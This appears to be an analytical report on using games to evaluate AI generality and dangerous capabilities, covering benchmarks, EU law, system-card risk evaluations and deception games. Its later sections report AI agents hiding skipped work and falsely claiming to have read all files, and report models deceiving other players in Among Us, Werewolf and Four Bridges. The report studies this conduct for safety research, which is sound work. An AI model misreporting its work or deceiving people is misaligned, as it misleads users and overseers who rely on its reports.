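| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 41.3% |

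The models rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But that is also the order in which they were released, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Release date would have predicted their order on the index just as well.

The gains also differ in size. From Opus 4.8 to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose about 42-fold and the automation rate about 2.5-fold. From Astra to Fable 5.2, the automation rate nearly doubled, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by less than a third. Game scores are even less informative with the provider adapter, because Astra already scores 99.9% and a model twice as good at freelance work could barely score higher.

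Another test of professional work gives a similar result. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* consists of 122 long tasks from 55 industries, with outcomes that testers can verify. Astra came fourth, passing 42.6% of the tasks. Two models passed 43.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 45.9%, four tasks more than Astra. Astra scored higher here than on the Remote Labor Index, as would be expected if easily checked work suits AI better, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

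### Togelius's case against language models

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who helped create GVGAI, has argued for years that AI researchers should use games as tests. His 2016 essay *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* also warns that making a program better at one game does not necessarily improve AI in general. In 2026, he and his colleagues argued that language models still lacked general game-playing ability. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that when a language model is given a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". "They absolutely suck. All of them," Togelius said of the models' GVGAI results in an interview quoted in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

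NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the reasons given by Togelius and his colleagues. Language models learn mostly from text, not from sequences of game states and actions, and they are poor at building up knowledge over a long session. When they succeed at a well-known game, they often depend on a harness built for that game. The researchers don't regard programming as a counterexample, because they see it as a kind of game with clear rules and goals and fast feedback from tests, on which the models have trained extensively.

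Later results contradict the claim of almost certain failure. Even in the GVGAI tests by Li and colleagues, including Togelius, Gemini 3 Flash matched or beat a strong planner in four of six games. Astra later completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence because the sequel shares much with the original game.

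The argument about harnesses has weakened too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game in which models had often explained the right strategy and then failed to follow it. In January, Kenny had believed that winning would take a carefully handmade harness (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). Astra built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. It nearly won on the first attempt and succeeded on the third, after 37,140 game turns. Astra could consult NetHack's source code, so the win is weak evidence about unfamiliar games, but it shows that a model can build the tools that people used to build for it.

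Togelius and his colleagues also proposed a harder test, and these results don't show whether AI systems could pass it. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store with only as much practice as a person needs. They note that people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours, while one learning program needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish one game. The closest existing test is AI GameStore, which uses simplified copies of popular games. In early 2026, the best models scored about 8% of the human median on it, and no one appears to have published results for Astra or Fable 5.2.

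GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed 6.3% of the freelance projects to a professional standard, more than any model before 2026. It could do some useful work despite failing at new games, presumably because much of that work is familiar. At least for the kinds of game in ARC-AGI-3, this is evidence against the conclusion in NYU Tandon's summary that an AI that cannot handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world.

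### Predicting success from a task's demands

If game scores alone predict little, a tester can compare the abilities a game requires with those another task requires. Researchers have tried to find such abilities with factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same systems do well. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks, none of them games, and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

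*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six popular games and compared the scores with results on other benchmarks. Each game drew on a different blend of abilities. Training a model on one game also improved its results on other games and on planning tasks outside games. This is better evidence of a connection than a correlation, because the improvement followed the training. But scores on a familiar game can also reflect memory. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, models did better when their output resembled the game's script, so the researchers changed names and rewrote the background.

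Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that factors, like difficulty in item response theory, depend heavily on which models and tests researchers include. They instead defined 18 scales in advance, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions, for example, need no more mathematical skill than one but leave more room for error.

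A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's level on each scale from how its success rate fell as the questions became more demanding. The next table applies this idea to two tasks, using invented numbers.

| | Learning new rules | Planning | Design knowledge | Amount of work |
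|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle game | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Advertising animation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Model's level | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The model can do everything the game requires, but it lacks the knowledge needed for the animation and cannot handle that much work. Making it better at learning rules would not help with the animation. Benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3 are designed to require almost no specialised knowledge, so testing a model on them cannot reveal that it lacks such knowledge.

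Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and the models' past results to predict which new questions a model would answer correctly. It did this better than methods that worked from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. But each question had a single answer, while in a game the demands change as the player learns, and an early mistake can make later steps harder. Ying and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sequences of decisions. They have already rated their 100 games on seven abilities, but nobody has yet used such ratings to predict results on the Remote Labor Index.

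### "Significant generality" in European law

Regulators need a definition of generality even without a good way to measure it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting how a model works. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify how wide the range must be or how to test it. One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should qualify.

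In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical criterion. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission emphasises language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The criterion is only indicative, so a large model that just transcribes speech is exempt, and a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still qualify if it is general.

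The guidelines exclude a model trained to play chess or video games from the definition, even if its training exceeded the compute threshold. This is clearly right for a chess program, but harder to judge for a model that outputs only joystick movements and can learn hundreds of unfamiliar games. Such a model would fail the criterion because of its output. Whether it qualified as an exception would depend on whether those games counted as hundreds of distinct tasks or as one task, playing games.

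A game test could provide evidence about such a model, but it would be a poor general threshold. If the Commission had set the threshold at even 5% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026, the rules would not have covered GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, though they were written for models like these. Compute and output type are crude measures, but a provider knows both before releasing the model, and neither changes with the harness.

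### Two scientific definitions

Researchers have proposed more detailed definitions, mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems out of 10 in each of ten areas from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with no points for storing new long-term memories.

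Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten abilities, but with separate entries for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). It proposes testing systems on held-out tasks and comparing the results for each ability with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults, which gives a profile across abilities instead of a total score.

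A total score, like an average over games, can hide differences in ability. A total of 50 could mean full marks in five areas and zero in the rest, or half marks in every area. Reporting a score for each area distinguishes the two cases. A total still lets readers follow progress with one number, and Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the individual scores.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives games only a small place. It tests whether a system can infer an unstated rule from feedback, but counts this as a minor part of on-the-spot reasoning. Under Google DeepMind's framework, unfamiliar games could test learning and planning. Unlike most question-and-answer tests, they require the player to decide what to find out and to use up actions finding it. A tester can then measure how much experience the system needed and compare it with how much people needed, as ARC Prize does.

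Researchers could test several dozen models on held-out games, standard tests of knowledge and coding, and the Remote Labor Index, which measures performance on freelance work. They could then check whether the game scores and standard tests together predict freelance performance better than the standard tests alone. The models would need to have been released within a few months of each other and use comparable harnesses, because general progress or differences in memory could otherwise produce a correlation.

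## Game tests as evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Scores on unfamiliar games might give early warning that a model can quickly learn skills nobody has tested. Some games might also bring out specific behaviour, such as deception. A misleading score would matter far more here than in predicting how well a model does freelance work, where an overestimate might leave a client with a poor animation.

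### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how such tests lead to a decision. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only vetted users can get it. For chemical and biological weapons, the process has four steps:

1. Anthropic defines thresholds in terms of harm. A model crosses the lower one if it gives people with basic technical training significant help in making a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.
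2. Anthropic chooses tasks from that field, such as planning how to obtain a virus or answering questions about virology images. Experts in chemical and biological defence also work with the model and rate how much it helps them.
3. Testers try to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, an effort known as elicitation. In several tests they used a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered its scores.
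4. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards it needs.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virus-planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold, though it said it was hard to be certain. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, mainly because the people who worked with it found it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

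No single score settled either question. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A model can also be released with restrictions. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone with safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

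### Where games appear in the safety documents

The September system card puts ARC-AGI in its chapter on general capabilities, apart from the risk evaluations. It reports that Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and that no ARC-AGI-3 result was available at release. None of the evaluations it lists for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research is a game. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and his headings for its risk evaluations don't include a game either. Both cards come from Anthropic, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Google gives games a formal role.

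A game score could still have an indirect influence. To judge whether AI is speeding up its own research, Anthropic tracks an index that uses item response theory to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number. Anthropic doesn't list the benchmarks next to the result, so ARC-AGI may or may not be among them. Even a good general index leaves much unmeasured. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

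ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to use in a release decision for a practical reason, which is that ARC Prize controls the private games. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the earlier Claude Fable 5. A developer that wanted to rely on such a score would need its own held-out games or an agreement with ARC Prize.

### Unfamiliar games as an early warning

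Dangerous-capability evaluations cover only the harms that someone has thought to test. A model that can learn a strange game in a few dozen moves might also learn to operate an unfamiliar industrial control system, even if nobody has tested it on one. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this ability without teaching anyone anything harmful. Software computes the scores, and the test requires no laboratory or panel of biologists. ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each of GPT-6 Astra's runs through the semi-private games, which is little compared with the cost of developing such a model.

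Games also give a model little reason to refuse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the company Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Outside testers without access to a version without safeguards can therefore learn very little from such questions, but they could still learn something from a puzzle game.

Among Anthropic's risk evaluations, a task about RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, is the closest to an unfamiliar game. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It has to work out what makes a score high, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score well. The data are unpublished, so the model cannot have seen them in training. Anthropic compares the model's results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in this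 field.

Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of these people at prediction and above the 75th at design. Anthropic calls the task an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design new biological sequences, and concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold despite these scores. Strong results on coloured grids should count for less as evidence of dangerous capabilities, since even strong results on an unfamiliar biology problem were not enough to show that the model had crossed the threshold.

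A low game score is even weaker evidence that a model is too limited to be dangerous, because the games don't test knowledge of biology or security. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with the standard harness, but it scored 0.55 on the virology questions, two and a half times the expert average.

The low score may not even reflect the model's ability to learn games. At low reasoning effort, changing the harness (the software around the model) raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. If a developer had required further tests for any model scoring above 50%, the choice of harness would have determined whether this model needed them. Someone trying to misuse the model would choose the better harness, so a risk evaluation has to do the same.

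ARC-AGI-3 also gave very little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and two months later Astra passed 50% with either harness. If a developer needs three months to prepare new safeguards, an alarm that goes off when a model is ready for release comes too late. Now that the benchmark is saturated, every leading model would set off the alarm.

A developer could still treat a high score on new games as a reason to look for skills that the existing evaluations don't cover, but a low score would not justify skipping any of those evaluations.

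### Werewolf and poker in Game Arena

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play each other, starting with chess. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model plays every other model many times, and the harnesses are open source. In February 2026, Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced two games with hidden information, Werewolf and poker.

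Werewolf is played entirely through conversation. Some players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who have to find out who is lying. Kelly presents the game as a safe setting for research on deception, since a model has to detect manipulation as a villager and practise it as a werewolf. On 22 January, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes did not match their public claims.

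The leaderboard gives each model one rating, which makes it hard to use for safety. A model could rank high because it catches liars, which a developer would welcome, or because it lies well, which would worry them. Separate ratings for the two roles would show why a model ranked high.

The poker benchmark uses Texas Hold'em with two players and no limit on bets. Good play includes bluffing, and in simple cases one can calculate how often to bluff. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and a player makes a final bet of 10, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay 10 for a chance to win 20. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins 20 a third of the time and loses 10 the other two-thirds, so it breaks even. The opponent can safely fold if the player bluffs less often than this, and profits by calling if the player bluffs more often.

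A model that bluffs a third of the time in this position has therefore found the right strategy, and its bluffing is not evidence of an inclination to deceive. Poker also involves so much luck that small differences in skill take many hands to detect. If one model wins an average of 0.1 chips per hand, with a standard deviation of 15 chips per hand, its lead exceeds the usual margin of error only after about 86,000 hands.

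### Among Us and other deception games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, was an early attempt to observe harmful behaviour in games. According to *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), it recorded harms, including deception, that an agent committed in scripted single-player text adventures. In such games, an agent can deceive only where the script allows it, and there is no other player to become suspicious. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) instead let language models talk freely in a game where one player secretly kills the others. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they were more persuasive in discussion.

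Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a larger test from the game *Among Us*. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or if 50 steps pass. The researchers gave the models only the rules, with no examples of deception or instructions to lie.

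They ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as impostor and one as crewmate. After a game, an impostor's rating changes from $R$ to

$$R' = R + 32\,(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the chance of winning that the ratings had predicted. An impostor with the same rating as the average crewmate has $E = 0.5$, so it gains 16 points by winning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models but not much better at catching impostors. For safety this is a worrying pattern, since it suggests that progress had helped liars more than lie detectors.

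Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call the impostor rating "Deception Elo", but an impostor can also win by killing where nobody is watching or by running out the clock. *WOLF* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier tests with such games for recording wins and eliminations but not which statements were lies or which lies other players caught. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined the dialogue from 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

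Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of Llama 3.3 in a direction associated with honesty. When they did this only to the impostors, their win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one version of the method and to 20% with another. Both findings could be right, because an impostor that tells the truth about itself will almost certainly lose, but once it hides its role, more elaborate deception may do little to improve its chances.

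Game tests that use models as opponents are also limited because a model that fools other models may not fool people. In Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) compared GPT-4o agents with human players in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of the games and tried to identify the mafia members. It did worse on the 35 games between GPT-4o agents than on the 28 games between people. GPT-4o may have been better at lying than the human players, or all the players in its games, including the innocent ones, may have sounded alike.

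### Does deception in a game predict deception elsewhere?

To lie well in Werewolf, a model has to keep a false story consistent and anticipate what others will believe, and it could use the same skills to deceive its users. Lying well in the game is therefore evidence that a model is capable of deception. It is little evidence that the model would choose to deceive users, since the game requires werewolves to lie.

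Casey and colleagues designed Four Bridges so that no player has to deceive. Four players each choose one of four rooms, three with food and one "death room", and only one player knows which is which. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two players in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point. If the informed player takes one food room and says nothing, and the others spread out, the four score 2, 2, 2 and −1. If it warns them and two of them share a food room, the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the informed player can score 2 either way.

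Eight models each played 49 games as the informed player. They deceived the other players in 73% of games overall, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad. Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room, while the two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another player. Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 games in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge.

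Casey and colleagues argue that the results are relevant outside games because many AI agents also have a goal, information that others lack, and no instruction to deceive. But they prompted the players to maximise their scores and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret. A model could reasonably have taken this as permission to keep quiet. They acknowledge that a model may give less weight to consequences in a game. They also suggest that a model will deceive less if it suspects it is being tested, which would make the measured rates of deception too low. These effects work in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which is larger.

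The rates are sensitive to small changes in the game. When all the players knew that one of them was informed, but not which one, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Grok's stayed high, and in 28 games it made false statements, nearly always denying that it knew anything. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal had little effect on any model except Opus 5, whose rate fell to 76%. Since one sentence moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 90% to 0% within the same game, neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would deceive someone in an office.

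The best evidence of a link between deception in games and dishonesty elsewhere comes from attempts to make models more honest. Casey and colleagues applied the honesty direction found by Herbster and colleagues to a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B. At full strength, it reduced deception in Four Bridges from 86% of games to none. A separate form of honesty training reduced it to 6%. Researchers had developed both methods on questions unrelated to the game, so the two kinds of deception probably share some internal causes. These results don't show that deception in games predicts dishonesty elsewhere, because an intervention that made lying impossible would also stop an otherwise honest model from bluffing in a game.

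A direct test would run the same models on a game and a realistic task. Casey and colleagues mention a suitable task, in which Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review a set of files. The agents skipped some files in most runs, and in most of those runs they hid the omission or falsely claimed to have read everything. If the models that deceived most in Four Bridges also deceived most often in the file review, the game would have some predictive value. With only eight models, though, a moderate correlation could easily be due to chance.

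### A hypothetical validation

Before using a game test to decide whether to release a model, someone would have to compare the test's alarms with the results of full evaluations. In an invented example, developers test 100 models on a set of unfamiliar games and also run complete biological evaluations, which find that ten of the models are dangerous. The table shows the results of setting the game test's alarm at different scores.

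| Alarm at a score of | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Harmless models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 18 | 72 |
| 70% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |

With the alarm set at 50%, the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the harmless ones. Only eight of its 26 alarms, or 31%, are correct, because harmless models are much more common. Two of the 74 models it clears are dangerous.

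If the developers skip the biological evaluation whenever the game test raises no alarm, they save 74 evaluations but overlook two dangerous models. This is worthwhile only if overlooking a dangerous model does less damage than the cost of 37 evaluations, which is hard to believe of a model that could help someone make a weapon. If they instead evaluate every model as before and run extra tests after an alarm, the two misses leave them no worse off, but they carry out 18 unnecessary investigations.

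With the alarm moved to 30%, the test misses none of the ten dangerous models, but ten are too few to establish that the problem is solved. A test that misses a quarter of all dangerous models would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than one in 20, the developers would need to run it on 59 dangerous models without a miss. If one model in ten is dangerous, they would have to evaluate about 590 models to find that many.

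They would also have to choose the alarm score before seeing the results, or they could pick whichever one happened to work best. The models would have to be reasonably independent, because ten versions from one training run don't count as ten models. The harness and reasoning effort would have to match those in later use. And the biological evaluations would have to correctly identify which models are dangerous, although Anthropic found this hard to do with confidence even for the lower of its thresholds.

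*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a method for part of this work. It analyses about 38,000 matches in 30 games and separates matches that ended early, through timeouts or repeated invalid moves, from those a model played properly and lost. This would help researchers avoid mistaking harness failures for a lack of ability. The paper also uses the models' skill profiles to predict how well they do at other tasks, such as mathematical problems. Researchers could try the same with tasks from biology or cybersecurity, but the dataset covers only 57 models. A warning based on game results would be useful only if most of those models were harmless, which would leave few dangerous ones to test it on.
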